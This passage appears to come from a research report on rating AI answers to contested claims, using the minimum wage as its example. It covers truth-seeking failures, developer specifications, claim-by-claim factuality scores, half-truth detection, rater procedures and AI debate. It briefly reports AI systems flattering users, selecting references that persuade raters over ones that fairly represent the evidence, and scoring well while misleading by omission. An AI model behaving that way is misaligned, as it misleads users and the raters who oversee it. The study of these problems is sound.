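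A model can also fail in how it reaches its answer. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from an Anthropic fellowship programme, describes truth-seeking as the ability to challenge one's own learned beliefs through reasoning and lists seven ways in which models fall short.

| Failure | How the researchers tried to measure it |
|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail | Scores from a language model acting as judge |
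| Putting acceptability ahead of evidence | The same judge |
| Repeating common wisdom | The same judge |
| Confirmation bias | Whether a model's initial belief predicts how its reasoning will change that belief |
| Latent sycophancy | Whether a user's support for a false answer makes the model's reasoning worse |
| Inconsistent beliefs | How well another model can predict an answer from answers to other questions |
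| Vagueness that nobody could disprove | Whether the answer helps another model predict outside information, such as search results |

On a set of difficult conceptual questions, the best judge's scores correlated at 0.595 with human ratings. The measure of vagueness failed. The researchers validated the consistency measure partly against models' rankings on LMArena, a public voting site. They found that length and style didn't explain the match, but public votes are still an odd way to measure truth-seeking.

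A rater comparing two answers may notice vagueness or concealed confusion, but can't tell from a single pair whether the model would have answered a user with a different opinion differently, or whether it contradicts itself elsewhere. Training against one failure rarely helped with the others, and about half the time it had no benefit or made them worse. The researchers describe the study as preliminary, but its results are a reason to score the six criteria separately.

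### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave, covers most of the six criteria (OpenAI, 2025). Under the spec, models should give views attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support" and avoid "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view. Deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding counts as lying by omission. To avoid sycophancy, models also shouldn't change the facts in an answer based on how the user phrases the question.

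Under the 2025 text, models should express doubt whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does. They should use everyday phrases such as "I think" and give percentages only on request. Such phrases sound natural in conversation, but the research on IPCC phrases suggests that many readers will misjudge how much doubt they convey.

OpenAI also ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking works for questions such as the capital of a country. On the minimum wage, raters would put Answer A at the top or the bottom depending on whether they believe that increases are harmless. The ranking is more useful if "right" means right about the state of the evidence, so that "Estimates for large increases conflict" can be a confident right answer.

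The sample answers don't always meet these criteria. When a user asks whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, the approved reply lists more money for public services on one side and weaker investment on the other, then concludes that the decision involves balancing revenue, economic impact and values. It doesn't indicate how large any of these effects is or how good the evidence for it is. A rater who copied that standard would reward answers for listing considerations, even without this information.

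In the 2025 text, only an explicit instruction can override the default of objectivity, but contextual cues can override the guidance on expressing doubt. If a user seems to want brisk replies, the model might therefore hedge less, but it shouldn't slant its answer.

In August 2026, OpenAI updated the Model Spec to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised the Spec around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

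Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults in the Model Spec. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. Models must still be truthful about their uncertainty, now as part of the value of honesty and transparency. The update removed most of the detailed guidance on style.

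In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 wording is probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's aims. Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, which are the cases where raters of contested claims need examples.

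In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. Claude should give balanced information where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly. Anthropic treats deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

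OpenAI and Anthropic want much the same kind of answer but differ in their emphasis on expert authority. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, a view's acceptance counts as well as the evidence for it, while Anthropic explicitly allows Claude to depart from official positions.

### Objections to the criteria

Models have good reason to defer to experts, who know which datasets are unreliable and which methods have failed before. A rater with three minutes can't check a model's independent reading of 70 studies. If raters reward a model for weighing evidence itself, it might learn to sound independent instead of weighing the evidence.

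On the other hand, a model that always defers to experts will repeat their mistakes. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes an imaginary chatbot in 1543, trained largely on church texts. A user asks it whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. One version rejects the idea because it contradicts the Pope. The truth-seeking version gives more weight to astronomical observations and to how well the theory predicts new ones.

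The example makes independence look easy because everyone now knows who was right and the Pope was not an expert on planets. A consensus among people who have studied the data is evidence, often the best that a non-specialist has. An answer should be free to depart from that consensus, but it should report the consensus and give specific evidence for departing from it, so that raters can check both. There is no clear consensus on the employment effects of minimum wages, so an answer on that question has to describe the evidence.

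Fairness requires applying the same standard of evidence to each side, even if one side then comes out ahead. A rater who discounts an estimate of job losses because its margin of error is wide should also discount an estimate of no job losses with an equally wide margin. Raters may want to reward answers that give both sides equal space in order to avoid political bias, but that would bring back false balance.

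Many readers simply want a short answer. OpenAI has responded to that demand. In March 2026 it updated one of its models, GPT-5.3 Instant, to cut unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", citing user feedback, and in May it made GPT-5.5 Instant less prone to overly long replies. A short answer can still meet most of the criteria:

> Raising the minimum wage probably reduces employment a little, on average. Most US studies of moderate increases point to small job losses. For large increases, such as California's $20 fast-food minimum, the estimates conflict.

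This version leaves out the named studies and the finding on hours, which a reader can ask for. It keeps the main conclusion, the disagreement and the difference between moderate and large increases. A rater should prefer it to a long answer that adds only general warnings about complexity.

Clear prose also deserves credit. ICD 203 includes clear and logical argument among its standards, and readers can't judge the evidence in an answer they can't follow. Fluent writing makes claims seem truer, but penalizing fluency would create a new spurious cue and teach models to write badly. Raters can check whether style is swaying them by imagining the same claims written differently. Split into bullet points, Answer A would look more like a claim-level analysis, but it would still offer no evidence for the price of the burger.

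## How can an answer be scored claim by claim?

A rater who wants to look past the style of Answer A can take the answer apart and check each piece. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to check on their own.
2. Gather evidence on each claim.
3. Label each claim according to the evidence.
4. Combine the labels into a score.

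This takes people a long time, so most recent systems use language models for every step.

### Counting supported claims

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three chatbots for short biographies. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts and checked each one against Wikipedia. Scoring whole sentences would have been too coarse, because a ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 facts on average and about 40% of sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

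An answer's score is the share of its facts that are supported, and a model's FActScore is the average score of its answers, excluding refusals. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%. Checking one biography cost about $4, so the researchers also built an automatic version, whose estimates were within 2% of the human scores.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because these assumptions roughly hold there, but none of them holds for claims about the minimum wage.

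SAFE, a system from 2024, searches the web instead of Wikipedia, so it works on other subjects. It also rewrites each claim to make sense on its own and discards claims it rates as irrelevant to the question. According to *MAD-Fact* (2025), SAFE agreed with paid annotators 72% of the time and was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. But *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports the criticism that the relevance check discards many claims SAFE could have verified.

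Some later systems save money by searching less. FaStFact, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, first uses the checking model's confidence to decide which claims need a search. This is risky for contested claims, because the model may be confident about points on which the sources disagree.

A very short answer can get a perfect FActScore, since the formula doesn't penalise missing facts. An answer can also raise its score by repeating one correct fact, as *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) points out. SAFE therefore combines precision with recall. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives the formulas for an answer with n claims, of which S are supported:

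precision = S / n

recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported facts needed for full recall. If K is 10, an answer with three claims, all supported, scores 0.46, while an answer with twelve claims, ten of them supported, scores 0.91. Recall only counts supported facts, so ten trivial ones count as much as ten important ones.

### When the sources conflict

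A checker that looks for any supporting source will accept "The $20 minimum wage cost California fast-food jobs", because Clemens and colleagues found losses. It could also accept "The $20 minimum wage cost California almost no fast-food jobs", because Dube's estimate was lower. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure for such conflicts between sources. The system splits an answer into claims in the usual way, then compares each claim with every document separately and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant.

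Let D⁺ be the number of documents that support a claim and D⁻ the number that contradict it. The two versions of the score are

CS-C = (number of claims with D⁺ > 0 and D⁻ > 0) / (number of all claims)

CS-R = average over claims of D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

Lower CS-C and CS-R scores are better. In one of the paper's examples, an answer makes six claims, each with at least one supporting document, so FActScore would give it full marks. Other documents contradict four of the six claims, so its CS-C is 0.67. Its CS-R is 0.38.

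CS-C treats a claim with nine documents supporting it and one contradicting it the same as a claim with five on each side, so using it alone would encourage false balance. CS-R gives the first claim 0.1 and the second 0.5. CS-C also misses plain falsehoods. If every document contradicts a claim, the documents don't conflict with each other, so the claim adds nothing to CS-C, while its CS-R is 1.

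Liu and colleagues count a document as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the claim. They chose this rule to protect qualified statements. Papers on both sides can then support a claim such as "small losses from moderate increases, disputed effects from large ones."

The researchers assembled ConflictBench to test whether the system recognises conflicts. It contains 2,293 claims paired with documents, drawn from five existing datasets, and the documents conflict in 1,280 cases. The table shows how often the system was right when Gemini 3.5 Flash did the labelling.

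| Source dataset | Kind of conflict | Claims | Correct when documents conflict | Correct when they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraQA | Altered passages | 798 | 90.6% | 100% |
| MacNoise-NQ | Altered passages | 199 | 88.3% | 96.2% |
| MacNoise-TQA | Altered passages | 211 | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| AmbigDocs | Ambiguous questions | 651 | 84.2% | 100% |
| ConflictingQA | Differing opinions on the web | 434 | 93.5% | 83.5% |
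| All | | 2,293 | 90.1% | 97.7% |

The overall figures somewhat overstate the system's performance. In the first four datasets, a case without conflict consists of one supporting document and two documents about unrelated questions, which is easy to recognise. ConflictingQA uses real web pages on disputed questions and is the closest to contested claims. On it, the system found a conflict in about one in six of the cases labelled as having none, and in 29% with Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are based on only 79 cases, and some labels may be wrong. The researchers reviewed 50 errors from the whole benchmark and traced 28 to incorrect or outdated labels.

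Liu and colleagues then had three models write short reports on 100 disputed topics from ConflictingQA, using the conflicting web pages. Asking the models to hedge and acknowledge disagreement hardly changed their scores. GPT-5.4 Mini's CS-C fell from 0.513 to 0.502 with the most detailed instructions, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.539 to 0.558.

The researchers suspect that the measure is partly at fault, although the models may also have ignored the instructions. A model that follows the instructions may write "A reports X; B reports Y". The system splits this into two claims, finds a document that contradicts each one and counts two conflicts. Answer B's sentence about California has this form, so the measure could penalise Answer B for acknowledging disagreement, even though it is meant to reward that.

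Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, where a model rated how well sources support the claims in Wikipedia biographies, from −1 (refuted) to 1 (fully supported). The model scored the claim "Some accounts report that Washington opposed flogging" no higher than zero because the source also mentioned accounts that said the opposite. It had treated a claim about the accounts as a claim about Washington, although one account that he opposed flogging is enough to make the claim true.

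A rater can avoid this mistake by keeping each claim's attribution when scoring it. "Clemens and colleagues estimated 3.5% fewer jobs" is true whatever Dube found. Liu and colleagues also suggest merging related statements into one qualified claim before scoring.

Walden and colleagues' scale also helps with contested subjects because it can record partial support, which a yes-or-no label can't. In the main text of the biographies, 35.7% of claims had only partial support.

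ConflictScore can also help a model correct its answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Liu and colleagues had four models answer using web pages, showed them the conflicts ConflictScore had found and asked them to answer again. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite going from 84.9% to 89.0%. General advice to pay attention to the evidence raised that model's accuracy only to 86.8%.

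In one case, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. It then changed its answer because several pages wrongly said that chewing it was illegal. ConflictScore gives every document the same weight, however reliable it is. Ten news articles about the estimate by Clemens and colleagues would count as ten documents, even though they all report the same study.

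### What splitting loses

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) lists five properties of a good split of a sentence into claims. Each claim should be the right size for the checker, be verifiable, follow from the original sentence and make sense on its own. Together, the claims should cover everything in the sentence that can be checked.

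Splitting an answer into very small pieces causes errors. The researchers had the same model split single sentences from ChatGPT biographies using two sets of instructions. FActScore's instructions produced about 11 pieces per sentence, while those from VeriScore, a later system that extracts only verifiable claims, produced about three. VeriScore's splits led to better verdicts, with an F1 score (which balances precision and recall) of 82.8, compared with 73.7 for FActScore's.

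Part of the reason is that this test counted a sentence as supported only if every piece of it was supported. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of true pieces, and its errors are independent, a true sentence passes 94% of the time when split into three pieces and 80% of the time when split into eleven.

Splitting a text into too few pieces didn't work well either. Across six tests, a system that produced fewer than two pieces per text scored 65.9, and FActScore's instructions, which produced 23 pieces, scored 65.5. Magomere and colleagues trained a model that produced about eight pieces and scored 71.8. The system with the fewest pieces used different models, so piece size may not explain all of the gap between its score and 71.8.

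Splitting an answer into very small claims also produces some that hardly need evidence. Walden and colleagues found "There was a cabinet" among the claims split from a biography. Enough claims like this can raise a weak answer's score.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* that scoring claims generally works better than scoring whole sentences. They measured whether a model repeats a claim when it answers the same question several times, but a model can consistently repeat one side of a dispute.

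A claim can also lose its meaning when a checker considers its parts separately. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had small models split each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, find evidence for each part and then combine the results. On FEVER, a set of short claims that a single passage can usually settle, Gemma2-9B reached the right verdict 88.7% of the time when it read claims whole, but 61.1% of the time when it used the six-part template.

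The template seems to be the cause, because Gemma2-9B scored 93.3% when it split the same claims into ordinary atomic claims. But on a dataset whose claims usually contain about three facts, another small model, Qwen3-4B, scored 5.3 points lower with atomic splitting than when it read claims whole.

Dey and Collomosse focused mainly on verdicts that are right for the wrong reasons. One cause is patchwork evidence, where each document supports part of a claim and none supports the whole. For example, one paper covers California's $20 minimum wage, and another links large minimum wage increases to shorter hours. Each supports part of the claim that the $20 minimum cut workers' hours, but neither measured hours in California's fast-food restaurants.

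One measure of the problem is the share of a model's "supported" verdicts that cite text implying the claim. For Gemma2-9B, that share was 49.7% when it judged FEVER claims whole. The true figure is probably higher, because a second model judged the citations strictly. On FEVER, the second model rejected 38% of the verdicts that human labels justified, even when given the right evidence.

One remedy is to compare the evidence with the full claim again after checking its parts. This recovered about half of the accuracy lost by using the template. A human rater can do the same by labelling the parts and then rereading the original sentence.

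Raters also need to check the words that join claims. Answer A suggests that jobs are safe because staff stay longer and training costs fall. Both reasons could be true and jobs could still disappear. "Because" makes a causal claim, which is lost if the rater splits the sentence at the conjunctions. The model trained by Magomere and colleagues lists such relations before splitting a sentence, so that the pieces keep them.

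### Misleading omissions

Checking claims one by one doesn't reveal what an answer leaves out. In *The Missing Parts*, Tang, Wang and Tung (2025) call an accurate claim a half-truth if it leaves out evidence that would make its implied conclusion much less plausible. In their example, a politician says that unemployment is at a 50-year low and that this shows the government's policies are working. The figure is right, but the politician leaves out that most of the new jobs are part-time or gig work and that many discouraged workers no longer count as unemployed.

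The TRACER system sorts the evidence into what the claim mentions and what it leaves out. It then infers the conclusion the speaker wants people to draw and lists the assumptions behind it. For each assumption, it checks whether the conclusion would still hold if the assumption were false. This resembles the earlier test of imagining a reader who learns the missing fact later. On 2,000 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, adding TRACER to an existing checker raised the F1 score for half-truths from 44.4 to 60.5.

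TRACER had a large advantage because its evidence came from articles in which journalists had already found the missing facts. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested RADAR, a system that has to find those facts itself. RADAR gives the same search results to two copies of a model. The "Politician" builds the best case for the claim, the "Scientist" looks for missing context, and a third copy then decides. RADAR's F1 score for half-truths was 61.1 with the journalists' evidence and 56.5 with search results.

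RADAR's overall accuracy with search results was 77.7%, slightly above the 75% a system would get by always answering "false", since three quarters of the test claims are false. On AVeriTeC, a second dataset with a category for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, RADAR's F1 score for that category was only 23.8. The main tests used GPT-4o mini, and stronger models may do better, but on these results raters can't rely on an automated system to find omissions.

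A machine can still suggest what might be missing. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes OmiGraph, which models what news articles leave out. This improved misinformation detection by 5.4 F1 points on average. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) also writes out the missing fact. That would be more useful to a rater, who could check the fact and decide whether it matters.

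### Scoring confidence without a verdict

Nobody can look up the true effect of the minimum wage on employment, so a rater can't simply mark a stated probability as right or wrong. But a panel of experts can give its credence, the probability that it assigns to a claim. The Brier score then provides a way to score an answer's confidence. It sets the penalty for stating a probability p at (p − o)², where o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the panel's credence is q, the expected penalty is

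q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on the answer. The second reflects how uncertain the panel is, and no answer can reduce it.

| Panel's credence (q) | Answer states (p) | Part of the penalty due to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.1225 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.0004 |
| 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.2209 |

When the panel leans only slightly towards a claim, stating 0.95 incurs about twelve times the penalty of stating 0.5. When the panel is nearly certain that the claim is true, stating 0.5 incurs the larger penalty. Over the two questions in the table, the total penalty is 0.1229 for always stating 0.95 and 0.2309 for always stating 0.5. A model could therefore benefit from constant confidence unless the questions include enough open ones and enough claims that are probably false.

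Most answers express probability in words, which raters have to translate into numbers. The US intelligence range for "likely" is 0.55 to 0.8. If q is 0.6, reading "probably" as 0.55 gives a penalty of 0.0025, and reading it as 0.8 gives 0.04. Reading a flat "No" as 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.3025, so the number a rater picks for "probably" matters much less than whether the answer says "probably" or "No".

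The panel also needs a precise claim, because an economist might give a credence of 0.8 to "reduces employment at all" and 0.3 to "reduces employment noticeably". The share of economists who agree with a statement can't replace their credences, since it doesn't show how sure each of them is.

The Brier score also doesn't reward an answer for reporting that experts are divided. Suppose half the panel gives a claim 0.3 and the other half gives it 0.9. The average is 0.6, and stating 0.6 minimises the expected penalty, just as it would if every member had said 0.6. Readers would want to know whether the panel was split or unanimous, so raters have to score that information separately.

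The score is also limited by the quality of the panel. An answer that departs from expert opinion for a good reason receives the same penalty as one that departs from it out of ignorance.

### Scoring the two minimum-wage answers

The scores below are illustrative and don't come from a study. They are based on the six papers behind the two answers: two by Dube (one comparing states, one on California), one each by Neumark and Shirley, Dube and Zipperer, and Clemens and colleagues, and one on the effects of large and small increases. A claim earns 1 point if the papers support it as worded, half a point if they conflict or support only part of it, and nothing if none of them addresses it.

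| Claims in Answer A | Number | Evidence | Points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A higher minimum wage raises pay | 1 | Restaurant pay rose 7.7% more in states that raised their minimum | 1 |
| It takes away no jobs; the predicted losses never came | 2 | Dube's state comparison fits this, but most estimates collected by Neumark and Shirley are negative | ½ |
| Thirty states raised their minimum; restaurant pay there pulled ahead | 2 | Dube's state comparison | 1 |
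| Restaurants kept hiring at the same pace | 1 | Jobs per resident rose 0.3% more, give or take 3.3 points | 1 |
| Employers' power over wages, turnover, staff staying longer, training costs, burger prices | 5 | None of the six papers, as described here | 0 |

| Claims in Answer B | Number | Evidence | Points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate increases probably reduce employment a little | 1 | Both reviews of the literature; "probably" leaves room for Dube's state comparison | 1 |
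| The evidence on large increases conflicts | 1 | The two California studies | 1 |
| Most estimates are negative; 79% are; 46% clearly so | 3 | Neumark and Shirley | 1 |
| The typical loss is small; it cancels about 13% of the gain in pay | 2 | Dube and Zipperer | 1 |
| Clemens and colleagues estimated 3.5% fewer jobs | 1 | Their study | 1 |
| Dube estimated almost no change | 1 | Fits only the smaller of Dube's two estimates | ½ |
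| Hours may fall; the cut is just under an hour a week | 2 | One paper | 1 |
| Dozens of studies address jobs, one the finding on hours | 1 | The papers above | 1 |

Answer A earns 5 points for 11 claims, or 0.45, and Answer B earns 11½ for 12, or 0.96. The five claims without evidence may well be true, and other papers might support them. If any supporting source were enough, as in FActScore, Dube's state comparison would earn Answer A full points for its two claims about jobs and raise its score to 0.55.

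Answer A could do much better by leaving things out:

> **Answer A, shortened.** A higher minimum wage raises workers' pay. Since 2013, thirty states have raised their minimum wage above the federal level. Restaurant workers' pay in those states has pulled ahead of pay elsewhere, and restaurants have kept hiring at the same pace.

Every remaining claim has support, so this version scores 1.00 and beats Answer B. But it is still misleading, because most readers would conclude that higher minimum wages cost no jobs.

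A coverage term can correct this. It measures how many of the facts that matter appear in the answer. For this example, suppose there are six:

- most US estimates point to job losses
- the typical loss is small
- the estimates for large increases conflict
- hours may fall
- Dube's comparison of states found no clear loss of restaurant jobs
- restaurant pay rose faster in states that raised their minimum

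Answer B includes the first four. Both versions of Answer A include only the last two. The three-sentence answer from the previous section includes the first three, and the papers support all its claims. If w is the weight of coverage, the combined score is

(1 − w) × accuracy + w × coverage

| Answer | Coverage | w = 0 | w = 0.15 | w = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 of 6 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
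| Answer A, shortened | 2 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Three-sentence answer | 3 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Answer B | 4 of 6 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Answer B scores higher than the shortened Answer A when coverage makes up more than about 11% of the score, and higher than the three-sentence answer when it makes up more than 20%. A developer who wants brief replies could reasonably choose a weight between those two figures. Much of this ranking depends on the half-point for the sentence about Dube's California estimates, since correcting that sentence would put Answer B first at any coverage weight above zero.

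The list of facts matters as much as the weight, and two economists who disagree about the minimum wage would probably draw up different lists. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds its list automatically from documents retrieved for the question and accounts for each fact's importance. If the first three facts in the example counted double, Answer B would overtake the shortened Answer A at 7% instead of 11%, but it would need 27% to overtake the three-sentence answer.

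## Who should rate contested claims, and with what help?

A rater without training in economics can't easily list the facts an answer about the minimum wage should include. Developers have mostly helped such raters by putting sources beside the answer. This lets a rater check whether a claim has support, but someone still has to point out the evidence the answer left out.

### Checking an answer against its sources

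In three projects from 2021 and 2022, developers trained a language model to back up its answers with passages found through a web search. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, designed the most detailed rating procedure of the three, for a model that OpenAI had built on GPT-3. Raters compared two answers in seven steps:

1. Read the question and flag it if it makes no sense or shouldn't have an answer.
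2. Read the first answer and its quoted passages.
3. Rate how trustworthy the sources are.
4. Mark how well supported and how relevant each claim is.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant material, useful information and coherence.
7. Decide which answer is more useful overall.

A claim counted as supported if a reliable source backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters didn't have to judge its truth themselves, which the researchers thought would be difficult and subjective. The instructions for the final choice ranked unsupported information as the most important consideration and coherence as the fourth.

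A comparison took about ten minutes on average, and OpenAI paid by the hour, so raters didn't lose money by being careful. Two raters agreed 73% of the time. But for most of the project, the claim-by-claim work was optional in nine out of ten comparisons, and only the final choice was used in training. The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this didn't significantly improve its predictions of raters' choices.

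Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, used a simpler procedure for DeepMind's GopherCite model. Each answer came with a single passage quoted word for word and the title of the page it came from. Raters marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and as supported if the passage convinced them that the whole answer was true. They were told not to search for anything and to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. If only one answer passed both tests, raters had to prefer it. Otherwise, they could choose the one that took less reading or used more fluent English.

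In the first round of rater screening by Menick and colleagues, 100 people judged 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated. Only 24 met the threshold of 85% agreement with the researchers. Such a test removes careless raters, but on a contested claim it could also remove careful ones who disagree with the researchers.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to conversations with Sparrow, another DeepMind model. Before seeing any replies, raters decided whether the model should search the internet. They then judged several replies, some with a short web passage and some without. For each reply with a passage, they answered the same two questions about plausibility and support. For each of the others, they judged whether a quotation from the internet could support it.

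When Sparrow gave evidence with a reply, raters judged the reply plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. In a separate set of 100 conversations, some of the researchers fact-checked Sparrow's replies and judged around 80% true or mostly true. The people who held those conversations weren't trying to get false replies, and Glaese and colleagues note that finding them isn't hard for someone who tries.

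GopherCite's results show how often an answer can be supported by a quote without being true. On TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, raters who saw the quoted passages marked 59.3% of answers plausible and supported. When raters judged the same answers against a list of trusted correct and incorrect answers, they found only 22.2% both truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers weren't literally true, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of the favorable ratings.

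A contested claim can pass the same checks even when nobody misreads the source, because a rater who sees only a quotation from Clemens and colleagues may never learn that Dube's study exists. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if they don't represent the evidence fairly. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted a question's built-in assumptions. Menick and colleagues also note that quotations don't solve the problem of presenting one view as true where society has reached no consensus.

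### Screening raters and filtering their answers

More specific questions can make raters more consistent. Glaese and colleagues had two people judge each conversation, once against a general rule forbidding harmful statements and once against a list of specific rules. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, raters scored 0.37 on the general rule and 0.53 on whether the model had broken any of the specific rules. The rules concerned harm rather than evidence, but the result gives some support to scoring the six criteria for a good answer separately.

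*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger collection from the chip maker Nvidia, with over 40,000 comparisons and more than 6,400 raters. Three to five people independently rated each pair of answers, on a scale from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", and explained their choice in a sentence or two. Raters of science and technology questions needed a relevant degree.

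| Project | Sources shown | Could raters search? | What raters judged | Main quality control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Several quoted passages | Not required | Each claim (usually optional), then the whole answer | Paid trial and checks against researchers' ratings |
| GopherCite | One quoted passage | No | Whole answer | 85% agreement with researchers |
| Sparrow | One passage for some replies | Not required | Whole reply | Tutorial and comprehension checks |
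| HelpSteer3 | None added | Encouraged | Whole answer | Several raters, with outliers removed |

HelpSteer3 raters, unlike GopherCite raters, could look for studies that an answer had left out, though Nvidia banned them from using language models. They gave only an overall preference and a short reason, so the dataset doesn't record which claims they checked.

Nvidia then kept only the three ratings of each pair that were closest together, and excluded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. Suppose five raters score a pair of minimum-wage answers −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The filter keeps the first three, and their rounded average is −2. The final label is that the first answer is "better", and it doesn't record that two raters favoured the second. If the pair had only three ratings, −2, 1 and 2, Nvidia would have excluded it.

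Wang and colleagues removed the most discordant ratings from their dataset, reasoning that a wide spread means the task was too subjective or that raters missed something important. That is often true, but raters may also disagree because the evidence is mixed. The dataset's reported agreement of 0.89 is also hard to compare with WebGPT's 73%, because it was calculated after those ratings were removed.

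### Giving raters the opposing case

Nakano et al. and Menick et al. both suggested debate as a remedy for selective evidence. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a person decides between them. The hope is that each system will expose the other's omissions and weak claims.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. The study recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Each participant first judged a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, citing sources, and the participant could question them. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for one verdict, chosen at random,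 so it was right about half the time. Afterwards the participant judged the claim again. There were 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

| Participants | Accuracy with debate, before and after | Accuracy with a single adviser, before and after | Debate's final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
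| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical participants. The improvements of 15.2 and 4.7 points in the paper's abstract are margins over the single adviser, not gains from the starting point. They differ mainly because the adviser made mainstream participants less accurate and sceptical ones more accurate. The 4.7-point margin for sceptical participants isn't statistically significant (p = 0.2).

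A single adviser was persuasive whichever side it argued. When it correctly contradicted participants who had started out wrong, 74.7% of them changed to the right answer. When it wrongly contradicted participants who had started out right, only 49.3% kept the right answer. Combining all the sessions, participants ended up right 84% of the time with a correct adviser and 37% of the time with an incorrect one. If an adviser is right with probability c, their expected accuracy is therefore roughly

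0.84c + 0.37(1 − c)

This reaches debate's 70.1% when c is about 0.7. Debate's advantage therefore depends partly on comparing it with an adviser no better than chance. A rater helped by one model that is right 90% of the time might do better on average than one who watches a debate. But that rater would have trouble noticing the 10% of cases where the model is wrong, which are when a developer most needs the rater's judgement.

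Debate also improved participants' calibration, but not enough to make it good. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25. Debate did little to correct participants who were confident and wrong. Of those who began at least 70% sure of a wrong answer, a third changed their minds after a debate, compared with 42% after hearing one adviser, a difference that could be due to chance.

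All the claims had an expert verdict, so one debater was always defending the right answer. The study doesn't show what happens on questions that experts still dispute, such as the effect of a $20 minimum wage. Giving two debaters equal time on such a question could create false balance or suggest that one flat answer must be correct. Having them argue about whether an answer represents the evidence fairly might work better, though Rahman and colleagues did not test this. The opponent of Answer A would then have a reason to bring up the studies that found job losses, and the opponent of Answer B could point to Dube's larger California estimate.

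### Why raters disagree

Two raters can choose different answers for several reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Reason | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | A rater doesn't know of Dube's California study | Supply the study or ask a specialist |
| Ambiguity | One rater takes "reduces employment" to mean any loss, another a noticeable one | Define the claim |
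| Different prior beliefs | One rater expects employers to cut jobs, another doesn't | Present the opposing case and record both ratings |
| No stable preference | A rater would choose the other answer tomorrow | Repeat the comparison and give the rating less weight |

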